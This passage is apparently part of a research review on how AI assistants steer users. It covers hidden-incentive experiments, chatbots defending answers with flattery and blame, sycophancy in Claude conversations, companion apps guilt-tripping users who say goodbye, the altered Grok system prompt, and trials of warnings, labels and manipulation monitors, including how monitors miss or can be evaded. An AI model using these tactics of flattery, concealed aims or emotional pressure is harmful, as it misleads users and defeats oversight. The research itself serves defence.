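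Sabour and colleagues found that giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made no difference to people's decisions, and they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even without the list, the assistant was given the user's personality scores and instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before it replied. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model didn't need a list of tactics to cause harm, but not what would have happened if the model had been told only which product to sell. The book experiment suggests that a plain instruction to promote something can be very effective.

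Most users found the manipulative assistants helpful. After discussing purchases, 87% of those who used the version without listed tactics said it was helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, but 13% of users mentioned signs of them when the assistant had no listed tactics, and 29% did when it had them. The tactics may have made the assistant's motives easier to notice without making it more persuasive, but the groups were too small to be sure of this difference.

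Each participant talked to the same assistant about all three situations, which gives some evidence on whether people learn to recognize a bad adviser over time. They didn't become noticeably more careful. For purchases, the order of the situations made no difference. For emotional problems, people were slightly more likely to move to a harmful option in later situations, though this could be chance. Participants weren't told between conversations which option had been best, and they couldn't look up the products because the products had no brand names.

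Participants had only three conversations with the assistant, in about an hour, and didn't spend their own money. People might be more careful with a real purchase, or they might resist less if the assistant had given them good advice for months.

### What people believe after asking for advice

A hidden incentive can also affect a user's beliefs before there is anything to buy. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to pick an everyday question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high.

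The researchers used six versions of the assistant. Two had a hidden incentive that was harmful to the user, two had a hidden incentive that was in the user's interest, and two had no hidden incentive. One version in each pair used personal information about the user. For a user who felt lonely, for example, the harmful incentive was to make them more dependent on the assistant.

Across all six versions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points. This figure can't be compared with the shifts in the political experiments, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive. The direction of the changes is better evidence of steering. When the assistant had a harmful incentive, the odds that a user moved toward the harmful belief were about twice as high.

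Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcripts and each user's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, which is clearly better than chance. But the models' average errors were close to the 15.7 points that would result from predicting no change for every user. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average error of 14.3 points, and the worst did slightly worse than a prediction of no change. Giving the models details of the user's age, personality and values didn't reliably improve the predictions.

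Existing methods for detecting manipulative language were even less informative about how far people moved. Most had almost no correlation with the size of the change. The highest correlation was only 0.14, for a simple rating of how persuasive the assistant was. Users may ignore heavy flattery but change their minds after a mild suggestion. A company would therefore find it difficult to monitor steering by scanning conversations for suspicious phrases, and would probably have to measure what users believe or choose.

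### Pressing the user to decide

An assistant can pressure people even if nobody has given it a preferred answer. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) studies the conversations from a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent based on GPT-4o, while others wrote answers to nearly identical questions in an online survey.

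The programme was supposed to help people explore careers and commit to one. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had written on their own. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they had explored a wider range of options. A little doubt might benefit someone who has rushed into the wrong career, but the result suggests that conversation was worse than a static form at helping people settle on a plan.

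Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations from both studies to find out why. Survey participants saw each request for a decision once, and could write something vague and continue if they weren't ready. The agent repeated its request when someone hesitated. The participants who received the most demands for a decision reported the most doubt at the end.

One explanation is that people hold a choice less firmly if they feel pushed into it. But the doubt could also have caused the pressure, because the agent repeated its question when people hesitated. Random assignment means that differences between the two groups can reasonably be attributed to the agent. The amount of pressure was not randomly assigned, however, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of the evidence is observational, though they consider pressure the most likely explanation their data offer.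 A trial in which one version of the agent accepted the first "I don't know" would properly test whether pressure is the cause.

The transcripts also show that an auditor may learn little about an assistant's behaviour from its system prompt alone. The agent was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise had no detectable connection with how participants fared.

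### Passing a biased aim through other models

Reading an assistant's instructions is even less informative if the assistant is the last in a chain of models. A company might have one model interpret its aims, another check them against a policy, and a third talk to the customer. Li (2026), in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, tested whether a bias could survive this process, using GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 fictional choices between two options. Each option was better in one respect, and the user said both respects mattered equally. The hidden aim favoured one option, and Li repeated each test with the aim favouring the other.

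When the model that answered the user received the original aim, which included permission to deceive, it recommended the other option more often (30.4% of replies) than the target (14.8%). In the second arrangement, intermediate models rewrote the aim and removed dishonest methods before the answering model received it. That model then recommended the target in 26.0% of replies, the other option in 6.4%, and neither in 67.6%.

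The rewriting therefore didn't make the advice neutral. In one case, the user was choosing between two language courses, and the assistant told the user that the target course had fewer live sessions but recommended it anyway. A filter that removes only lies and pressure would have left this advice unchanged.

The two arrangements also differed in their prompts and number of models, so the rewriting may not be what reversed the advice. Li tested only one model and no human users, and most replies took no side. The experiment still raises a problem for anyone who hopes to expose a biased assistant by questioning it. If a user asked the final model whether it had instructions to deceive them, it could truthfully answer that it had seen none, because it had received only the rewritten version. Li didn't test how the model would answer.

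## Evidence from assistants in real use

In the ebook experiment, the researchers knew which books the assistant was promoting and could compare its users with people who had only a search page. Studies of ordinary use involve people with real problems and commercial assistants, but outside researchers rarely know whether an assistant has a target answer, and they usually have no comparison group. If someone leaves their partner after discussing the relationship with a chatbot, the transcript can't show whether the chatbot steered them, gave them good reasons, or made no difference. These studies are better suited to measuring how often an assistant behaves in a certain way and what people do when it does.

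### Challenging an answer

People who use AI at work are often told to question its output. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick studied what happened when employees of Boston Consulting Group did so. Walsh describes the results in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

The consultants used GPT-4 to advise the head of a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had up to an hour to study financial data and interviews with company insiders, then recommend one brand for investment. The task resembled their normal work, and full participation counted toward their annual bonuses. GPT-4 had no assigned target answer.

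The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 responded when a consultant checked a fact, exposed an inconsistency or disagreed. They classified the tactics in its replies as appeals to credibility, logic or emotion. According to Walsh, GPT-4 defended its original recommendation more strongly as the consultants pushed harder. It first added supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and stressed its effort, but still recommended the same brand. Further challenges brought a wider mix of tactics. One reply blamed the consultant: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data."

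Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Perhaps 244 people used the model and only 72 challenged it, which would mean that about seven in ten never did. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this reading, because it averages about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72 people, or one a minute for the full hour. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from a company that sells training in checking AI output, reports 132 challenges. That would be fewer than two for each of the 72 people, so the evidence about repeated challenges would come from a small number of them.

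The study matters because the advice to question the output relies on the reply helping the user judge the answer. If GPT-4 defends a bad recommendation as energetically as a good one, its defence does little to help the user tell them apart. The consultant also has more to check, since questioning one growth figure may produce a table of twelve others, all apparently supporting the same brand.

But the design doesn't cleanly separate persuasion from ordinary explanation. An honest analyst with a correct recommendation would also show the calculations and add evidence when a colleague asked for reasons, and the study's scheme would count this as an appeal to logic or credibility. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to compare GPT-4's replies when its first recommendation was right with its replies when it was wrong. The consultants also chose when to challenge the model, and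 may have done so most often when its answers were already poor.

Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, doubts that the business case had a correct answer and says a student might reasonably defend a recommendation against a professor. Graders did mark recommendations right or wrong against an official answer, but a sensible person could still have argued for another brand. The flattery and apologies gave the consultant no reason to prefer any brand, so they are better evidence of persuasion than the statistics.

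Other models have the opposite fault. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how often language models abandon an answer when a user disputes it. Casual but assertive objections succeeded 84.5% of the time, and models gave up correct answers as well as wrong ones. When simply asked whether it was sure, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in 93.9% of cases.

A user therefore can't reliably judge whether a model's original answer was right by whether it holds firm or gives way when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends opening a new session and asking the model to evaluate the competing answers, which at least removes the appearance of an argument between the model and its user. These results come from older models, including the 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may respond differently.

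### Handing over judgement

Many users don't argue with the assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or act against those values, and called this disempowerment potential. A high rating doesn't establish that anyone came to harm. A doctor, for example, has power over a patient by controlling access to medicines and shaping how the patient understands the illness, but whether the patient suffers depends on how the doctor uses that power.

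Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For moral judgement, for example, it was supposed to choose moderate if the user regularly relied on the assistant to decide what was right, and severe if the user did so systematically. To protect privacy, the researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

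Severe ratings were rare. The most common type, for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were much more frequent in some areas of life, as the table shows.

| Subject of conversation | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential |
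|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

About 40% of all conversations were about software development, so an average across all subjects greatly understates the risk to someone asking about a marriage or an illness.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. They found apparent cases of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages drafted by the assistant and later felt the words weren't really their own. The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

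Most of this wasn't steering. Where users risked forming false beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement, in which the assistant made users more certain of a conclusion they had supplied themselves. For example, a user might suspect that relatives and government agencies were following them, and the assistant would call ordinary events proof.

In other conversations, the assistant came closer to steering the user. Some users described a quarrel, and the assistant told them that the other person was "toxic" or a narcissist and whether to end the relationship. Others asked it to write every line of a romantic exchange and tell them when to send it, then returned for the next line after each reply. An assistant used this way decides much of what two people say to each other, although the logs contain no evidence that anyone had given it a target answer.

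The logs provide little evidence that long conversations expose mistakes. In most of the groups involving false beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation continued. Users who feared persecution sometimes asked whether they were crazy, which could have been a useful check, but the assistant reassured them and they treated its reply as further proof. However, these groups include only conversations that the classifier had flagged, so they probably leave out those in which a well-timed question led the assistant to correct the user early on.

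In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. People who give feedback may differ from other users, and an immediate rating can't capture later regret. Still, training an assistant to earn approval could encourage disempowering behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured the more disempowering of two responses.

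In the feedback data, which run from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to these models. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

All these rates depend on how well one language model can judge another's conversations. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation mild and the model rated it moderate, they would count as agreeing, even though only the model's rating would put the conversation in the table above.

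Because severe cases are rare, even a small classifier error rate can distort the count. In a million conversations, a rate of 0.076% means 760 severe cases. If the classifier wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 500 of those 760 would be false alarms. Cases can also be undercounted, since the initial screening missed a little over a tenth of the moderate and severe ones. Neither a person nor a model can always tell from a transcript whether a belief is false. For example, someone who says that a former partner is stalking them may be right.

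### Keeping the user from leaving

What the operator wants from the user is easier to guess in companion apps. These apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Their operators have a reason to keep people talking, so they may be steering users toward an action, staying in the conversation, rather than toward a belief.

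In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers examined the apps' replies to these farewells, 200 from each app.

| App | Replies with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
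| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These replies came after very short conversations, so they didn't depend on a long relationship between user and chatbot.

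The manipulation rate of about a third applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 12% of real conversations on Flourish and 23% on an older chatbot called Cleverbot. If people say goodbye equally often on the other five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations there would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share would be higher among people who talk for a long time, since they were more likely to say goodbye.

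De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and people could then leave at once or continue. After the polite goodbye, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also increased both measures, but by less.

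Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, so objecting to the chatbot was part of what kept them in the conversation. Many also answered politely, as they might to someone whose feelings they didn't want to hurt.

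This is fairly good evidence that deployed chatbots act in ways that serve their operators at the user's expense, though weaker evidence that the operators planned it. De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, a mental health app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), which produced no manipulative farewells, as they had predicted. But one app with different aims can't show why the others behaved as they did. Several of the others offer many fictional characters, and a model playing a jealous lover might beg the user to stay simply because jealous lovers in fiction do. An operator that never asked for such replies could also leave them in place after discovering that they keep people online.

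The tactics may not benefit companies in the long run. In a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such messages made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect, which gives companies an incentive to choose less obvious ones.

### What users notice

Users seem less likely to recognise a tactic when it resembles normal help. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. The manipulative replies included flattery, biased information, requests for private details and attempts to prolong the conversation.

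Participants readily objected to chatbots that pretended to have professional authority, pushed a commercial agenda, intruded on their privacy or agreed with them without good reason. They were more likely to overlook politeness, flattery and excessive length, which they had come to expect from chatbots. They were especially likely to do so when they were concentrating on a task or trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

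Most people who asked an assistant which of two savings accounts to open would notice if it replied with an advertisement for a bank. If it instead wrote six friendly paragraphs, four of them about that bank's account, the reply might look thorough.

Most participants resisted replies they thought were deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of these replies because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was responsible.

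The study is small, and participants judged prepared scenarios instead of conversations about their own lives. They also saw a neutral reply next to each manipulative one, which ordinary users don't. That probably made the manipulation easier to spot, so the tactics they missed are more informative than the ones they caught.

Crude steering is therefore the kind most likely to become public. On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's salary. Some of Grok's replies included the statement that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions isn't reliable evidence.

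xAI then confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt. It called this an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that the change had violated its policies. The company did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

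Users caught the change because Grok inserted the same subject where it plainly didn't belong, and because its replies were public, so people could compare them. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, each reply would at least have been on topic. If the replies had been private, each user would have had no others to compare theirs with. A user who questioned Grok about South African politics might then have gotten a longer argument for the same position, but no sign that anyone had changed its instructions that morning.

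## Trials of protections other than more conversation

Users noticed the change to Grok on their own because the steering was clumsy. To protect people from subtler steering, researchers have tested labels and warnings, lessons given before people talk to an assistant, and software that comments on the assistant's replies. The trials measure whether a protection changes what users end up believing or choosing. Many also measure whether it makes users more aware of the steering, and a protection can do either without the other.

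### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The simplest label identifies the writer as an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. On average, the messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far readers' views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

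Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in conversation. The trial ran in late July 2026, a week before European Union rules began requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Each of the 1,500 UK participants talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide this goal. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no label had some reason to expect a slant.

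One group saw no label. Another saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label, but their card also described the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and a command to conceal its goal.

| What participants saw | Movement toward the campaign's policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
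| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People probably learned nothing new from the AI label. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Nearly everyone in the labelled group could recall the label afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Seeing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect and made people more aware of it. They agreed more strongly, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads. In the earlier political budget experiment, people who worked out for themselves that an assistant was slanted seemed to be swayed as much as everyone else. Participants who read the card knew this from the first message, which may be why it helped them more.

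The card contained several pieces of information, and the trial can't show which ones mattered. The researchers also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. A bigger problem is that the card depends on the operator being honest. A company that wants to lure its users won't disclose the target answer, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even an honest operator would have nothing to put on the card if the bias came from training and nobody had written it down.

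### Warning users about persuasion

Anyone can write a general warning, so it doesn't need the operator's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans in two studies. Participants in the first discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and those in the second discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models had instructions to change participants' minds.

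Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second study, another group read this and also learned which side the model would take.

The warnings reduced the shift in people's attitudes by 48%. Learning which side the model was on had no detectable extra benefit, which suggests that users can protect themselves to some extent without knowing which answer the model is steering them toward. But the second study divided 1,216 people into three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

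This figure may understate how much of the real persuasion the warnings removed. The model usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who first give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time even without being persuaded, which a warning can't prevent. The comparison between people with and without a warning is still fair because the warnings were randomly assigned.

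The warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. However, Orchinik and Rand tested it only against a model that was trying to persuade. They leave open whether it would also make people ignore accurate information, such as evidence against a conspiracy theory.

Warnings did much less in the ebook experiment. The warning and labels that Salvi and colleagues tested lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about six percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Steering may be easier to resist on a political question because people already have an opinion and can keep it. A reader who discounts the praise for one unfamiliar book still has to choose a book, using descriptions written by the same assistant.

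A warning can also lower users' opinion of an assistant without reducing its influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' physiological signals. Users rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensing, but how their attitudes shifted showed no matching change. The disclosure always came partway through the sessions, so the lower ratings may partly reflect session order. A trial that disclosed the sensing to only some users would settle this.

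### Training users beforehand

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In their 15-minute game, LLMimic, players act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, and wrong choices raise their error score. They then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and produce persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they pick the better of two acceptable replies to earn a reward, and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

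The researchers had 274 US adults either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with one of three agents based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause, as a fraudster might. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and prioritized certain "Featured" hotels. Participants knew that any payments were imaginary, but the researchers asked them to treat them as real.

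Players had 42% lower odds of giving the money or choosing the promoted hotel. This means the percentage who gave in was lower by less than 42%. If half of the people who watched the video had given in, for example, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is very uncertain, because the data are compatible with a reduction in odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

It isn't clear why the game worked. Players scored 55 out of 70 on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, compared with 51 for other participants. But they were no more likely to say they notice when AI influences their decisions, and people with higher scores were not noticeably better at resisting the agents. In the hotel task, players rated the agent as more persuasive and more truthful than other participants did, although fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted.

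The game also made people less likely to donate to the charity, so some of what they learned may have been a general reluctance to pay. A protection that reduces acceptance of true and false answers equally doesn't increase the truth advantage. There are slight signs that players could tell the requests apart. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $72 compared with $62) and less to the fraudster ($43 compared with $61). These comparisons involve few people, and Fan and colleagues present them only as a pattern.

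### Marking tactics as they appear

Someone who has read a warning or played a game still has to recognise steering when it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that points out steering to the user. They tested it with a version of Shen and colleagues' assistant with a harmful hidden incentive, this time running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For instance, the assistant might nudge a user who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

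After the assistant's third reply, DISARM interrupts the user with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it puts a small tag under every reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Suppose the assistant writes, "Someone as sharp as you shouldn't settle for a savings account." If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the compliment, labels it as flattery, explains how flattery can affect a reader and describes the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary shows how many replies have used such tactics so far.

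The 488 US participants sent the assistant between seven and ten messages, with or without DISARM. Those without it moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) for those with it. DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and had less faith in the assistant's good intentions (3.5, compared with 5.0). Both groups became about 11 points more certain of their own ratings by the end, so being warned of manipulation hadn't made DISARM users less certain.

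This is the largest reduction in any of these trials, but DISARM used information that no ordinary user could give it. Before each reply, the assistant wrote a private plan that named its tactic and its incentive, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its agreement with human readers was close to chance. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, so the task is hard for people too.

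The tags may also explain only part of DISARM's effect. Everyone who used DISARM received the opening notice, the tags, the explanations and a description of the hidden incentive, and no group received the notice alone. Since a plain warning halved the movement in the political studies, a simpler version of DISARM might have worked nearly as well. Smith and colleagues suggest testing its parts separately.

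DISARM users rarely challenged the assistant's motives. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages these users sent, including those from before the notice, and fewer than 5% did so. About 41% offered no resistance, 28% disputed the assistant's claims, and 24% tried to change how it replied, for example by asking for other options. People who went along with the assistant more often also moved further toward the harmful belief, and those who disputed its claims moved slightly less. This might mean that arguing back protects people, or that people who are hard to persuade argue more.

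### Alerts that users can dismiss

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads only the conversation, as a browser extension could. The monitor appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. When the underlying language model detects manipulation, the dog barks and shows a short message that names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think again.

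The 150 US participants planned a trip to Paris and did research for a presentation with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers scripted ten of its replies to include a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, favouring one brand, or claiming to have human memories. After each of these replies, the participant had to make a choice. The researchers counted how often participants followed the assistant's suggestion and how many manipulative replies they flagged by clicking an icon.

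Two groups read a briefing on the tactics before they started, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups received alerts from the dog during the conversation. One group could dismiss an alert and continue, while the other had to type a response first.

| Help that participants received | Followed the assistant | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
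| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. But people who saw these alerts flagged hardly any more manipulative replies than people who had no help, and they were no more likely to report after the tasks that manipulation had been present. Alerts may make people hesitate without teaching them anything they can report later.

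The researchers had expected the compulsory response to work best, because making people stop and think had reduced their reliance on AI in simpler tasks. They suggest that writing a response may use up attention that people need to examine the assistant's message, but they didn't measure attention. The two alert groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the results don't prove that a forced pause makes an alert worse. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed moderate differences, including a real benefit from the briefings.

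Noticing a tactic didn't seem to be associated with resisting it. Across all groups, participants flagged claims of human experience most often (14%), but accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged 4% of the flattering replies and accepted 77% of the suggestions in them.

A suggestion that follows a compliment may still be a good one, so some of the fall in compliance could be people turning down sensible advice. False alarms make this more likely. In the group that could dismiss alerts, each person received about 13 replies that set off the monitor, and the researchers had scripted about four of these to be neutral. Human readers found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of the neutral replies.

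The monitor would probably do worse outside the laboratory. For brand bias, the assistant had instructions to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The monitor had instructions to look for almost the same imbalance. A real sponsor wouldn't publish its instructions, and could change them once monitors had learned to detect the bias they produce.

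### Objections to alerts and monitors

Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot". Users who see the warnings may assume the situation is under control and keep talking to an assistant they ought to leave. They might also get used to frequent warnings and stop reading them. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the trial couldn't show whether DISARM would persuade anyone to leave. The researchers recommend pairing serious warnings with a clear way out, such as a new conversation, a different assistant or a source that isn't an AI.

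An alert also doesn't supply the information the assistant left out, whereas an opposing debater could in the story experiments. Someone who learns that an assistant is flattering them into a risky investment still doesn't know what a safe one would earn.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor is a second source of persuasion, because it changes how people interpret another system's messages as they read them. In their trial, the monitor changed people's choices but did not lead them to report more manipulation. A company could use such a monitor to warn users about its competitors' products but not its own. The researchers therefore want independent auditors to examine the monitor as well as the assistant.

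A monitor must also read every message, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected these conversations could also work out which users are easiest to steer. In the trial, people who trusted AI more followed the assistant more often and reported less manipulation, although the researchers measured trust only at the end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that monitors should run on the user's own device. Their prototype's classifier ran on a server they controlled, but they chose a freely available model so that others could build a local version.

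### Checking outside the conversation

Looking something up could protect users even if they don't recognise the AI's tactic. Participants couldn't look things up in several of the steering experiments, including the one with ebooks.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) studied whether web searches help people catch an assistant's errors. Some participants saw search results alongside the assistant's answer, and others ran their own searches. In both groups, about 91% of the results included the correct answer. The groups were about equally good at detecting false statements, which the researchers attribute to the information in the results. Running their own searches also helped people recognise when the assistant was right, but seeing results alongside the answer did not.

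However, these were mistakes by an assistant that wasn't steering anyone toward a target answer. A steering assistant can respond to what the user finds, perhaps by saying that a bad review is out of date. If it also supplies the search results, leaving out the nine in ten that contained the right answer would help it steer the user.

The *AI Watchdog* trial did let people look up hotels while an assistant steered them. For the trip to Paris, the assistant praised one hotel as "a boutique gem" and described a nearby alternative in a single plain sentence. The praised hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Both hotels were real, and participants had links to their Google listings. Even so, half of the people who received no help (15 of 30) chose the praised hotel, compared with 13% of those with alerts they could dismiss (four of 30).

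An easily accessible source was therefore not enough for many people, who may have seen no reason to open it. The alerts might have worked partly by giving them a reason, but the published results compare people's choices without separating those who opened the links from those who didn't. Because every group had the links, the trial also can't show how many people avoided the worse hotel because of them. Even users who know about the manipulation seem to rarely ask for evidence. Only 21 of the 1,927 messages from DISARM users demanded sources or proof, and the assistant still selects which sources to offer in response.

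A direct test would have an assistant argue for an assigned answer and randomly choose which users can search the web. No such trial seems to have been published, though one may have been overlooked.
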